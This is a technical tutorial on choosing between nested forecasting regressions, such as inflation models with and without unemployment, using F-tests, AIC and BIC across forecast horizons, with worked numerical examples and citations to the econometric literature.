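# Comparing nested forecasting models with F-tests, AIC and BIC at different forecast horizons

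## Setting up the comparison: nested models, horizons and two different questions

A forecasting regression is an equation that predicts a future value of a variable from data available today. Two models are nested when the smaller is the larger with some coefficients set to zero, so choosing between them means deciding whether to include the larger model's extra predictors. There are three standard tools for making this choice. The F-test checks whether the extra coefficients could plausibly all be zero. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) each give a model a score that combines its misfit with a penalty for its number of coefficients, and the model with the lower score is preferred. The three tools can select different models, and their selections can change with the forecast horizon, h, which is the number of periods ahead being forecast.

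Much of the work on this problem comes from economics, and a good deal of it concerns inflation. The Phillips curve is the idea that inflation tends to fall when unemployment is high. If that is right, a forecast from past inflation and unemployment should beat a forecast from past inflation alone. In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, Stock and Watson (2008) surveyed fifteen years of attempts, ran a large exercise of their own, and concluded that adding unemployment improves the forecast only some of the time. Economists are still making such comparisons. *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (2026) compares 3,968 randomly generated combinations of predictors with traditional Phillips curves and models that use only past inflation.

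### Two regressions for inflation

The general form of an h-step forecasting regression is

y(t+h) = a + b'x(t) + e(t+h)

Here y(t+h) is the target, a is the constant, x(t) is the list of predictors observed at date t, and b'x(t) is the sum of the predictors, each multiplied by its coefficient. The error e(t+h) contains everything that moves the target between t and t+h and that the predictors miss. When h is more than one, the errors of successive forecasts share some of the same shocks, which causes problems for the F-test, AIC and BIC.

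For the inflation example, let Δπ(t) be the change in inflation from the previous quarter to quarter t, and u(t) the unemployment rate. The pair is then

smaller model: y(t+h) = a + b1 Δπ(t) + b2 Δπ(t−1) + e(t+h)

larger model: y(t+h) = a + b1 Δπ(t) + b2 Δπ(t−1) + c u(t) + e(t+h)

Setting c to zero turns the larger model into the smaller one. The number of added predictors, q, is 1.

Models can easily stop being nested by accident. Stock and Watson used the AIC to choose the number of lags (past values) separately for each equation, from one to six without unemployment and up to four with it. If this gives five lags of inflation in the first equation and three in the second, neither model contains the other and the ordinary F-test no longer applies. *The Predictive Content of the Output Gap for Inflation* (Clark and McCracken, 2003) keeps its two models strictly nested by using two lags of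 the change in inflation in both, at one quarter ahead and at four. The added predictor is the output gap, the difference between an economy's output and its estimated potential, which plays the same role as unemployment.

### What "four quarters ahead" means

Suppose quarterly inflation, at annual rates, is 2, 3, 2 and 5 percent over the next year. If the target is inflation in the fourth quarter, the value to forecast is 5 percent. A cumulated target is the sum over all four quarters, 12, or equivalently their average, 3 percent, which is inflation over the year as a whole. Stock and Watson define y as average inflation over the next h quarters minus inflation in the current quarter.

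Dividing the sum by h shrinks both models' errors by the same factor, so it cannot change which model wins. Replacing the cumulated target with the value in period h can change the winner, because a predictor whose effect on inflation fades after next quarter still affects the year's total but may be useless for forecasting the fourth quarter.

There are also two ways to produce the forecast. To make a direct forecast, the forecaster regresses the target h periods ahead on today's information, estimating a separate regression for each h. This method doesn't require a forecast of unemployment, because the equation uses only today's unemployment.

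To make an iterated forecast h periods ahead, the forecaster applies a one-period model h times, using each forecast as input to the next. In the simplest case, a coefficient of 0.8 on the latest value becomes 0.8 to the fourth power, about 0.41, after four quarters. If the model includes unemployment, the forecaster also needs an equation to forecast unemployment for the later steps.

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010) report in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* that the iterated method makes fuller use of the data, that the direct method is less sensitive to a wrongly specified model, and that the more important advantage varies from series to series. The h-step equation above uses the direct method.

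### Why fit cannot decide

Least squares, the usual way to estimate these equations, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals (SSR), which measures how poorly a model fits the data used to estimate it. The larger model can always match the smaller one's SSR by setting c to zero. In real data, some other value of c almost always gives a lower SSR, even if unemployment has no connection to inflation. A forecaster who chose the model with the lowest SSR would therefore end up including every available variable, which is why the textbook section *Selecting predictors* rules the method out.

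The forecaster wants a low mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average squared error on data not used in estimation. Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, shows that for one-period forecasts with a constant error variance, the average squared residual understates the MSFE by about 2kσ²/n, where k is the number of coefficients, σ² the error variance and n the number of observations. Half of that gap arises because the estimated coefficients partly fit the noise in the sample, which lowers the average squared residual by kσ²/n. The other half arises because fitting that noise makes the coefficients less accurate, which adds error when the forecaster applies them to new data.

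Suppose there are 100 observations, the error variance is 1, and the unemployment rate has no predictive value. The smaller model has three coefficients, so its average squared residual is about 0.97 and its MSFE is about 1.03. The larger model adds a fourth coefficient for the unemployment rate, which lowers the average squared residual to about 0.96 but raises the MSFE to about 1.04. The fit therefore improves by 0.01 while the forecasts get worse by the same amount.

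### Nonzero, or worth estimating?

A forecaster deciding whether to include unemployment in the model may be asking whether the true c differs from zero, or whether including an estimated c will lower the MSFE, given the data at hand. In *Advances in Forecast Evaluation* (2011), Todd Clark and Michael McCracken call the first a question of population-level predictive ability and the second a question of finite-sample predictive ability. If the true coefficients were known, the larger model would forecast better whenever c is not zero, but in practice they have to be estimated.

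The two questions can have different answers, because a larger model can be true and still forecast worse. Suppose the error variance is still 1, unemployment also has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the other predictors, and its true coefficient is 0.05. Leaving unemployment out of a one-quarter forecast adds 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, to the MSFE. Including it adds the sampling variance of the estimated coefficient, which is about 0.01 with 100 quarters of data, so the smaller model forecasts better. With 1,000 quarters, the sampling variance drops to 0.001 and the larger model forecasts better. The two models have equal MSFE at 400 quarters, or 100 years of data.

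Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, treat this as normal in economic forecasting. They model a weak predictor as one whose coefficient shrinks as the sample grows, so that its predictive value never becomes large relative to the error in estimating the coefficient. They also cite their earlier simulations, in which inflation depended on the output gap but a simple regression on past inflation often forecast as well as the true model or better.

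A test can reject the hypothesis that two nested models are equally accurate even when the smaller one has the lower MSFE in that sample. As Clark and McCracken explain in the 2011 survey, the hypothesis concerns the true coefficients, and a rejection implies that the larger model would forecast more accurately given a very large sample. Their *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* (2009) develops a test for the finite-sample question instead. The null hypothesis of that test is that the added coefficients are not zero, but small enough that the two models should forecast equally well.

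Their output-gap study of 2003 shows the two kinds of evidence parting company in real data. Over the full sample the coefficient on the gap was highly significant at both horizons. Clark and McCracken then made forecasts for 1977 to 2001, each from models estimated only on earlier data, and divided the root mean squared error (the square root of the MSFE) of the model with the gap by that of the model without it. A ratio below 1 means that the gap helped. These are the results for one of their inflation measures, the GDP price index, with the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of potential output:

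| Forecast period | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–84 | 0.973 | 0.897 |
| 1985–92 | 0.947 | 0.841 |
| 1993–2001 | 0.995 | 1.070 |

Stock and Watson's figures for unemployment at the one-year horizon have a similar shape: a ratio of 0.89 for 1970–83 and 1.01 for 1984–96.

Estimation noise like that calculated above probably doesn't fully explain the deterioration. The 2003 draft attributed most of it to shifts in the gap's coefficient over time. The abstract of the published version of *The Predictive Content of the Output Gap for Inflation* (2006) gives more weight to the explanation that forecast comparisons over a few years are noisy and often miss a real effect. The draft's simulations give this some support. In artificial data with a stable relationship, the range containing 90 percent of the ratios nearly always included 1, and every ratio in the table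 falls inside its simulated range. A ratio of 1.070 over nine years is therefore weak evidence that the gap had stopped mattering, though the draft also found that a stable relationship was unlikely to produce a breakdown in that particular decade.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The F-test, AIC and BIC can meaningfully compare two models only if both have the same target, in the same transformation, over the same observations. Comparing a regression in logarithms with one in levels breaks this rule. Modern Forecasting's *Comparing additive and multiplicative regressions using AIC in R* explains that the AIC of a model for log(y) is on a different scale from the AIC of a model for y, so the two values need an adjustment before they can be compared. A difference in units also makes the comparison invalid. The misfit part of both AIC and BIC is n ln(SSR/n), and recording 3 percent as 0.03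 instead of 3 divides the SSR by 10,000. With 100 observations, that lowers the score by 921 points, while the AIC penalty for an extra coefficient is only 2 points.

The condition on observations is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the forecaster has 100 quarters of inflation and unemployment. The smaller model needs inflation from two quarters before date t, so at h = 1 it can use dates 3 to 99, which gives 97 rows. The larger model also includes unemployment at t and in the three quarters before it. Its first usable date is 4, so most regression software will drop the incomplete row for date 3 and fit the model to the remaining 96.

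Dropping even one row can distort the comparison. Suppose the dropped quarter had a squared residual of 9 in the smaller model, while the others average 1. Losing it improves the larger model's AIC by nearly 8 points even if unemployment explains nothing, which almost offsets the 8-point penalty for four unemployment coefficients. The guarantee about the SSR also no longer holds, since it requires both models to be fitted to the same data. The remedy is to fit both models to only the rows the larger one can use, choose between them, and then re-estimate the chosen model on every row available to it. The same remedy applies when an added predictor's records begin later than the target's.

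Ng and Perron (2005), in *A Note on the Selection of Time Series Models*, studied this problem for autoregressions, which predict a variable from its own past values and lose one observation for each added lag. In their simulations, the number of lags that AIC and BIC selected depended on whether the researcher held the number of observations fixed across the candidates, whether the variance estimate had a correction for the number of coefficients, and which sample size went into the penalty. Methods that held the observations fixed gave the most precise choices. These effects occur in finite samples, including samples of a few hundred quarters, so two researchers with the same data and the same criterion can pick different models simply because their software has different defaults.

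Software can also differ in the AIC formula it uses. Hyndman (2023), in *AIC calculations*, explains why two R functions return different AICs for the same regression. The full formula contains constants that many programs leave out, and it counts the error variance as an extra parameter. For 100 observations, the full version is about 286 points higher than the short one, n ln(SSR/n) + 2k. Either works if both models use the same one. Hyndman also notes in *Facts and fallacies of the AIC*, republished on R-bloggers, that a model for differenced data has fewer observations than a model for the original series, so their AICs are not comparable even when the models are equivalent.

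For the same reasons, scores at different horizons can't be compared. Moving from h = 1 to h = 4 changes the target, and in the example it also cuts the smaller model's rows from 97 to 94. Average inflation over a year may well be smoother than inflation in a single quarter, which could give the four-quarter regression a lower AIC even if it is no better at forecasting its target. The valid comparison is between the smaller and larger models at the same horizon, first at h = 1 and then at h = 4. To see how the result changes with the horizon, a forecaster should also use the same starting dates for every horizon, limited to those the longest horizon allows. Otherwise, the three extra quarters of data at h = 1 could account for the change.

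## Testing the added predictors with an F-test

The larger model nearly always has the lower SSR, so the F-test measures whether the drop is bigger than useless predictors would produce by chance. The statistic is

F = [(SSR small − SSR large) / q] / [SSR large / (n − k)]

where k is the number of coefficients in the larger model. The top half is the drop in the SSR per added predictor. The bottom half divides the larger model's SSR by n − k, the degrees of freedom, which gives an estimate of the error variance σ².

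The null hypothesis is that all q added coefficients are zero. Even if they are, estimating each one lowers the SSR by σ² on average, because it fits some of the noise. The numerator and denominator of F therefore both estimate σ², and F averages about 1. F can be well above 1 by chance, so the forecaster compares it with a critical value that it exceeds only 5 percent of the time when the null hypothesis is true. The critical value depends on q and n − k, and any statistics package can compute it.

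Suppose the forecaster has 100 usable quarters and includes only one past change in inflation in each model. The smaller model has a constant and Δπ(t), and the larger model adds u(t), so k is 3 and q is 1. If the SSRs are 104 and 100, the numerator is 4, the denominator is 100/97, or 1.03, and F is 3.88. The 5% critical value is about 3.94, so the test narrowly fails to reject the hypothesis that unemployment has no predictive value. If the smaller model's SSR were 104.1, the test would reject that hypothesis.

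When q is more than 1, the F-test assesses the added predictors jointly. This matters when the predictors are closely related, such as unemployment in four successive quarters. The four values are so similar that the regression may not be able to separate their effects, so each coefficient may look insignificant by itself even though the group clearly improves the fit.

### The t statistic and the likelihood ratio

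With one added predictor, F is the square of the t statistic, which is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. In the example, t is 1.97 in absolute value, just below the critical value of 1.98. Unlike F, t has a sign, so a forecaster who decided in advance to test only for a negative coefficient on unemployment could use a one-sided test. The critical value would then be about −1.66, and a t statistic of −1.97 would be significant.

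Some forecasting models don't use least squares. One example is a logistic regression for the probability that a recession starts next quarter. For these, the forecaster can use the likelihood ratio statistic,

LR = 2 (ln L large − ln L small)

where L is the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under the fitted model. In large samples, if the added coefficients are zero, LR follows a chi-square distribution with q degrees of freedom. The 5% critical value for q = 1 is 3.84.

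For a regression with normal errors, LR equals n ln(SSR small/SSR large). In the inflation example, LR is 100 ln(1.04), or 3.92, so the likelihood ratio test rejects the null hypothesis, although the F-test doesn't. The two statistics contain the same information, but the F-test is the better choice for a regression because it accounts for the uncertainty in the estimate of σ², which the chi-square critical value does not.

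### What the test assumes

The F distribution is exact only if the errors are normal and uncorrelated with equal variance, and the predictors are unrelated to the errors at every date. *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2009) points out that any one of these conditions rules out a wide range of economic and financial data. Past inflation, for example, violates the condition on predictors because this quarter's error feeds into next quarter's predictor. In large samples, this violation and non-normal errors usually do little harm, but a very persistent predictor can still distort the test.

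Correlated errors are more serious. In one-quarter forecasts they often come from missing lags. If inflation depends on its last four changes and the models include only one, part of the effect of the missing lags carries over from one error to the next. Unemployment also moves slowly, so a run of positive errors can coincide with a long spell of low unemployment. The ordinary formula treats each of those quarters as independent evidence, which makes F too large. Adding lags to both models can fix this at h = 1. At longer horizons the errors overlap, and the test needs a separate correction.

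Unequal error variances can also inflate F. Suppose inflation was hardest to predict in the quarters when unemployment was furthest from its average. Those quarters have the most influence on the estimated coefficient, so the estimate is less precise than the ordinary formula implies. The usual remedy is a standard error that allows the error variance to differ between observations. The forecaster then tests the coefficients with a Wald statistic, which uses their estimated variances instead of the two SSRs.

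### Searching over many predictors

The 5 percent error rate applies to a single comparison that the forecaster chose before looking at the data. If a forecaster tests m useless predictors that are unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^m. That is 40 percent for 10 predictors, 64 percent for 20 and 92 percent for 50. To keep the overall rate at 5 percent with 20 predictors, each test would need a significance level of about 0.26 percent. In the inflation example, this raises the critical value from 3.94 to about 9.6.

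Correlation among the candidates usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but it doesn't change how many to expect on average. With 3,968 combinations of predictors, as in *Latent Variable Phillips Curve*, about 198 would pass a valid 5% test on average even if none had any predictive value.

The final result may not show that the forecaster tried several start dates, lag lengths and measures of unemployment, then reported the F statistic for the best pair of models. Giles and Giles (1992) explain in *Pre-Test Estimation and Testing in Econometrics* that when one test determines the specification, later tests generally no longer have their stated error rates. The coefficient estimates are affected too, because whether the forecaster reports those of the smaller or the larger model depends on chance. Testing on one part of the sample and estimating on another doesn't remove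 that effect.

A sequence of nested models is an exception. A forecaster might start with four lags and drop the longest remaining lag at each step, testing each model against the one accepted just before it. Giles and Giles note that the forecaster can then control the overall error rate. With independent 5% tests, three steps give a 14% chance of at least one false rejection, and setting a stricter level for each step lowers that chance.

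### When an added predictor lowers the forecast error

Even a perfectly valid F-test doesn't settle whether estimating the added coefficients lowers the MSFE. For one-step forecasts with uncorrelated errors of equal variance, the answer depends on the signal strength,

λ = n × (variance the added predictors explain) / σ²

The explained variance here is only what the added predictors contribute beyond the smaller model. Leaving them out raises the MSFE by that amount, λσ²/n, while including them adds estimation error of about qσ²/n. The larger model therefore forecasts better when λ is greater than q.

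The earlier example with a coefficient of 0.05 fits this rule. Its signal strength is 0.25 with 100 quarters of data, 1 at the break-even point of 400 quarters and 2.5 with 1,000.

The forecaster can't observe λ but can estimate it from F. The added predictors lower the SSR by (q + λ)σ² on average, so F averages about 1 + λ/q. At break-even, that is 2. With one added predictor, this corresponds to a drop in the SSR of 2σ². Half of the drop is fitted noise, which makes forecasts of new data worse by enough to cancel the other half. (The AIC's threshold is also near F = 2.)

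In the worked example, an F of 3.88 gives an estimated λ of about 2.9, well above the break-even value of 1. The best guess is therefore that unemployment improves the forecast, even though the F-test did not reject a coefficient of zero. But this estimate is very rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval for λ from zero to about 15.

The break-even point also depends on how the forecaster updates the model. Clark and McCracken show that with a fixed-length estimation window, the required ratio of signal to estimation noise stays at 1. With an expanding window, the estimates become more precise as forecasting proceeds. If the forecast period is as long as the initial sample, a signal 0.69 times as strong, measured at the initial sample size, is enough for the models to forecast equally well on average.

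### Testing for a better forecast

In 1968 Carlos Toro-Vizcarrondo and Dudley Wallace published a test for this trade-off. It uses the ordinary F statistic, but its null hypothesis allows the added coefficients to be just large enough for the two models to perform equally well, rather than requiring them to be zero. The critical value comes from the noncentral F distribution, which describes F when λ is above zero.

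Their standard required the smaller model to be at least as accurate for every possible combination of predictor values, which holds only if λ is no more than 1, however many predictors the larger model adds. Wallace (1972), in *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression*, proposed averaging the squared errors instead. For errors in predicting the target's expected value, the smaller model meets this standard if λ is no more than q, the number of added predictors. If four added predictors have a combined λ of 3, the smaller model is more accurate on average, but the larger one is more accurate for some combinations of predictor values. With one added predictor, the two standards are the same.

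Goodnight and Wallace (1972) published critical values for the averaged version in *Operational Techniques and Tables for Making Weak MSE Tests for Restrictions*. They define noncentrality as half of λ, so break-even appears in their tables as q/2.

These tests relied on the classical assumptions. Clark and McCracken's 2009 paper on in-sample tests replaces most of them with a large-sample approximation in which the added coefficients are about as small as the error in estimating them. For one-step forecasts with equal error variances, the break-even null hypothesis again has λ = q. With one added predictor, its 10% critical value is 5.217, compared with 2.706 for the null hypothesis that the coefficient is zero. The F of 3.88 in the inflation example falls between these values, so it is significant evidence at the 10% level that the coefficient on unemployment isn't zero, but not that including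 unemployment improves the forecast.

Clark and McCracken checked the approach on artificial data modelled on monthly stock returns. When the added predictors were useless, conventional tests at the 10% level favored the larger model in 9.2% to 12.2% of samples for one-month forecasts. The break-even tests did so in 0.7% to 2.5%.

In the same simulations, with 240 months of data and an error variance of 18, adding a useless predictor raised the average squared forecast error by 0.094. Adding a predictor with a coefficient of 0.3, somewhat above the break-even value of 0.229, lowered it by 0.086. Both changes are around half a percent of the error variance, so choosing the wrong model in a borderline case has little effect on forecast error.

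### How strict should the threshold be?

A forecaster could require F to exceed 2 (its average at break-even), the conventional 3.94, or Clark and McCracken's 5.22. The choice depends on which mistake matters more. The table shows how much each rule adds to the MSFE on average, in units of σ²/n, for one added predictor. With 100 observations and an error variance of 1, an entry of 1 means an increase of 0.01. The calculation assumes normal errors and treats the error variance as known.

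| Signal strength λ | Never include | Always include | Include if F > 2 | Include if F > 3.94 | Include if F > 5.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.64 | 2.48 | 2.94 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 2.68 |

At λ = 1, all three tests lead to worse forecasts than always including the predictor or never including it, because a predictor is more likely to pass when its coefficient has been overestimated by chance. At λ = 4, the conventional test leaves out a useful predictor about half the time. The strictest rule suits a researcher who wants to show that a predictor improves forecasts, but it produces less accurate forecasts than the looser rules when the predictor is moderately strong.

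One way to settle on a threshold is to minimize the largest possible regret, meaning the extra error compared with having known which model was better. In the table, the rule F > 2 has a regret of 0.57 at λ = 0 and 0.64 at λ = 4, so it comes close to balancing the two mistakes. Giles, Lieberman and Giles (1990), in *The Optimal Size of a Preliminary Test of Linear Restrictions*, calculated the balancing point for different numbers of added predictors. These are their results for 120 degrees of freedom, next to the standard 5% critical values:

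| Added predictors (q) | Threshold with least maximum regret | Its significance level | Standard 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 17% | 3.92 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 15% | 3.07 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 11% | 2.45 |
| 8 | 1.97 | 6% | 2.02 |
| 16 | 1.99 | 2% | 1.73 |

As q increases, the threshold stays near 2 but its significance level falls from 17 to 2 percent. By this standard, the conventional 5 percent test is too strict when q is small and too lenient when q is 16.

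Giles and colleagues also found that the rule of 2 sets the threshold too high when both models omit other relevant predictors, because the omissions inflate the estimate of σ² and lower F. For q = 1 and 120 degrees of freedom, the best threshold fell to 1.03 in the most severe case they examined. Their calculation treats the omitted predictors as fixed quantities, though. If they instead vary randomly and are unrelated to the included predictors, they are part of the error, and the threshold should stay close to 2.

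Forecasters can also shrink the added predictors' coefficients toward zero instead of keeping or dropping the predictors outright. James–Stein estimators do this by an amount that depends on the data. Toyoda and Wallace (1976), in *Optimal Critical Values for Pre-Testing in Regression*, derived their own test thresholds but declined to recommend them, because James–Stein estimators do better than any such test by the same measure of error. This advantage is guaranteed only with at least three added predictors.

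### Loose selection and sudden shifts

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, studied how to choose a significance level when the data may shift suddenly around the time of the forecast. They found that the break-even rule for a single predictor still applied when there were such shifts, and that this supports looser significance levels than the conventional ones. Their simulations used levels from 0.1 to 32 percent. One of these was 16 percent, which for one predictor is almost the same as requiring F to exceed 2.

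Unlike the inflation regressions above, their models use the predictors' values in the period being forecast, so the forecaster has to predict those values too. When the predictors had to be forecast and a break occurred after the forecast was made, the break dominated the MSFE and the significance level hardly mattered.

In other cases, the best level depended on which variables shifted. In the simulations in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, loose selection worked better when the break was in relevant predictors, because it kept more of the variables that carried the shift into the target. When only irrelevant predictors shifted, each one kept in the model made the forecast worse, and a model using only the target's own past was almost always better.

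A small coefficient that arises by chance can greatly increase the forecast error in that situation. With 100 observations and variances of 1, the estimated coefficient on a useless predictor could easily be 0.1. If that predictor then jumps by five standard deviations, the forecast moves by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the squared error on average. In normal times, including the predictor adds only about 0.01 on average.

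Loose thresholds also increase forecast error after a long search. According to the first row of the cost table, screening 20 useless and unrelated predictors one at a time at F > 2 would add about 0.11 to an MSFE of 1 with 100 observations, compared with 0.05 at the conventional threshold. The case for a threshold near 2 is therefore strongest when the forecaster has chosen a few plausible predictors in advance.

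## Scoring the same models with AIC and BIC

To use an F-test, a forecaster has to choose a significance level, and the best level for forecasting changes with the number of added predictors. AIC and BIC come with a rule already built in. Each starts from a model's misfit and adds a penalty for every coefficient, including the constant:

AIC = n ln(SSR/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(SSR/n) + k ln n

The forecaster fits both models to the same observations and picks the one with the lower score. Here are the scores for the earlier inflation example, with 100 quarters of data and unemployment as the one added predictor:

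| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients (k) | 2 | 3 |
| SSR | 104 | 100 |
| n ln(SSR/n) | 3.92 | 0 |
| AIC | 7.92 | 6.00 |
| BIC | 13.13 | 13.82 |

AIC favors the larger model by 1.92, and BIC favors the smaller one by 0.68. The F statistic for the same pair was 3.88, just below the 5% critical value of 3.94.

AIC and BIC give each model its own score, so a program can rank any number of models without a person looking at each one. This is useful to companies that forecast thousands of series. *Wielding Occam's razor* (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2022) describes algorithms that use information criteria to choose among as many as 30 versions of exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent observations more weight than old ones.

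### Where the AIC penalty comes from

AIC corrects for the gap of about 2kσ²/n by which SSR/n understates the MSFE, half of it from fitted noise and half from the resulting estimation error. Adding the gap back gives an estimate of the MSFE:

SSR/n + 2kσ²/n

The forecaster doesn't know σ², but SSR/n is a rough estimate of it. Substituting this gives

(SSR/n) × (1 + 2k/n)

In the example, the estimated MSFE is 1.04 × 1.04, or about 1.08, for the smaller model and 1.00 × 1.06, or 1.06, for the larger one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by n doesn't change which model has the lower value, and it turns the formula into

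n ln(SSR/n) + n ln(1 + 2k/n)

When k is small compared with n, ln(1 + 2k/n) is close to 2k/n, so the last term is about 2k and the result is the AIC. The chapter *Model Selection, Stein Shrinkage, and Model Averaging* in the textbook *Econometrics* (Hansen, 2022) uses the same steps to show that AIC and several other criteria estimate the same quantity. One of them, the Mallows criterion, uses a single estimate of σ² for both models. If that estimate comes from the larger model, the criterion selects the larger model exactly when F is greater than 2.

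Hirotugu Akaike, who introduced the AIC in 1973, derived it in a more general way. *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection* (2024) describes the question he was answering as which candidate would best predict new observations from the process that produced the data. He measured the quality of a prediction by the probability that the fitted model gives to the new observations, instead of by squared error. The general formula is

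AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

where L is the maximized likelihood. This version also works for models that don't use least squares, such as logistic regressions.

The general penalty has the same two halves. Hansen's chapter shows that in a regression with a known error variance, using estimated rather than true coefficients lowers −2 ln L by k on average in the estimation sample and raises it by k on average in new data, so the total correction is 2k. The errors don't have to be normal, but their variance must be the same for every observation.

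If unequal variances make the true sampling variance of the unemployment coefficient twice what the ordinary formula gives, both halves of the gap double for that coefficient, so the correct penalty is about 4 instead of 2. Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC) estimates the penalty from the data to allow for such problems, but Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) report in *Model Selection Techniques* that researchers rarely use it because it is hard to compute. Overlapping errors at longer horizons also make the ordinary penalty wrong.

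### A correction for small samples

AIC uses SSR/n in place of σ², which works badly when a model has many coefficients for the amount of data. The model fits so much of the noise that SSR/n falls well below σ², and the penalty ends up too small. The corrected version, AICc, adds a term that grows quickly as k approaches n:

AICc = AIC + 2(k + 1)(k + 2) / (n − k − 2)

The formula uses k + 1 rather than k because it counts the error variance as a parameter. This doesn't affect comparisons using ordinary AIC, since each model has one error variance and the extra 2 points cancel. The effect doesn't cancel in AICc, so the forecaster should check how the software counts parameters.

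With 100 observations, the correction raises the penalty for a third coefficient from 2 to only 2.17. But with 30 years of annual data, it raises the penalty for a tenth coefficient from 2 to 5.09, which is higher than BIC's penalty of ln 30, or 3.40.

The correction is exact for regressions with normal errors and fixed predictors, provided the model includes every relevant predictor. It is approximate for regressions on past inflation. AICc is nearly identical to AIC when n is large, so a forecaster who uses AIC loses little by always using AICc instead.

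### Where the BIC penalty comes from

BIC comes from asking which model is more likely to be true, given the data. If the forecaster considered the two models equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives the odds in favor of the larger model as the probability of the data under that model divided by the probability of the data under the smaller one.

The probability of the data under a model depends on the model's coefficients, which the forecaster does not know. Bayesians average the likelihood over all the values the coefficients could take, giving more weight to values that seemed plausible before the forecaster saw the data. These weights are called the prior, and the average is called the marginal likelihood.

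This average penalizes extra coefficients automatically. The best-fitting value of the unemployment coefficient c always gives at least as high a likelihood as c = 0, but the larger model's average also includes all the values of c that fit badly. If the prior allows c to be anywhere between −1 and 1 and the data are compatible only with values between −0.3 and −0.1, most of the prior's weight is on values with a very low likelihood.

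The size of the penalty depends on how wide the range of well-fitting values is. That range is proportional to the standard error of the estimated coefficient, which shrinks like 1/√n. Each coefficient therefore multiplies the marginal likelihood by something proportional to 1/√n, and k coefficients multiply it by n to the power −k/2. Taking −2 times the logarithm gives

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

For a regression with normal errors, −2 ln L is n ln(SSR/n) plus a constant, which gives the formula used above. Ding and colleagues give a similar explanation based on the volume of the region where the likelihood is high.

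Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, derived this result for independent observations and a family of distributions that includes the normal. He showed that the terms left out of the formula, including the effect of the prior, stay bounded as n grows, while the k ln n term keeps increasing. He also noted that his criterion favors smaller models more than Akaike's does with 8 or more observations, because ln 8 is 2.08 and Akaike's penalty uses 2 in place of ln n.

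The part that Schwarz left out can still decide a close comparison. In the inflation example, the difference in BIC implies odds of 0.71 to 1 for the larger model, or a probability of 42 percent. Suppose that unemployment and the errors both have a variance of 1, and that the prior for c is a normal distribution centered on zero. Treating the error variance as known, the exact odds for three priors are:

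| Standard deviation of the prior for c | Odds for the larger model |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.87 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.68 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.07 to 1 |

BIC is close to the result for a prior with a standard deviation of 1. Under that prior, it would be unsurprising if unemployment explained as much of the variation in inflation as all the shocks in the error term. A forecaster who expects predictors to be weak, as Clark and McCracken do, would choose a standard deviation closer to 0.1. With the same data, that forecaster would conclude that the larger model is more likely to be true.

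The odds also depend on the assumption that the models are equally likely beforehand. If unemployment were one of many candidates and had only a 10 percent chance of belonging in the model, the prior odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying 0.71 by 1/9 gives posterior odds of about 0.08 to 1.

### AIC and BIC as F-tests

For nested regressions, both criteria are equivalent to an F-test with an unusual critical value. AIC selects the larger model when the improvement in fit is greater than the extra penalty:

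n ln(SSR small / SSR large) > 2q

For BIC, the right-hand side is q ln n. The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio statistic, and rearranging the definition of F gives

SSR small / SSR large = 1 + qF / (n − k)

where k is the number of coefficients in the larger model. Substituting this into the two inequalities and solving for F gives the critical values. AIC adds the predictors when

F > ((n − k)/q) × (exp(2q/n) − 1)

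and BIC adds them when

F > ((n − k)/q) × (n^(q/n) − 1)

With n = 100, k = 3 and q = 1, the critical value is 97 × (exp(0.02) − 1), or 1.96, for AIC and 97 × (100^0.01 − 1), or 4.57, for BIC. The conventional F-test falls between them at 3.94. Here are the models that the three methods select for three values of F:

| F | p-value | AIC (1.96) | 5% F-test (3.94) | BIC (4.57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
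| 3.0 | 8.6% | Larger | Smaller | Smaller |
| 4.2 | 4.3% | Larger | Larger | Smaller |
| 6.0 | 1.6% | Larger | Larger | Larger |

If the larger model's SSR is 100, these three F statistics correspond to SSRs of 103.1, 104.3 and 106.2 for the smaller model. An increase of about 3 percent in the smaller model's SSR is therefore enough to change the result from one method favoring the inclusion of unemployment to all three favoring it.

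For a given pair of models and a given sample, though, all three methods depend only on F, so their results aren't independent evidence. A forecaster who knows F learns nothing more about the data by calculating AIC and BIC. When two of the methods select the larger model and one doesn't, F lies between the two highest critical values.

With one added predictor, the critical values for the t statistic are 1.40 for AIC, 1.98 for the 5% test and 2.14 for BIC, which are the square roots of those for F. Like F, the two criteria do not depend on the sign of the coefficient.

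Adding more predictors also affects the critical values differently. Suppose the forecaster keeps 100 observations and the same smaller model, but adds eight predictors instead of one. AIC's critical value barely falls, from 1.96 to 1.95, while BIC's rises from 4.57 to 5.01. The critical value for the 5% test falls from 3.94 to 2.04, because the average effect of eight useless predictors varies less from sample to sample than the effect of one.

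### The significance levels they imply

Each of these critical values implies a significance level. Aho (2017) observed that comparisons between significance tests and information criteria generally left out BIC and ignored the effects of sample size and the number of parameters. Both matter a great deal. The levels below come from the chi-square distribution with q degrees of freedom, which is accurate in large samples:

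| Added predictors (q) | AIC | BIC, n = 50 | BIC, n = 100 | BIC, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
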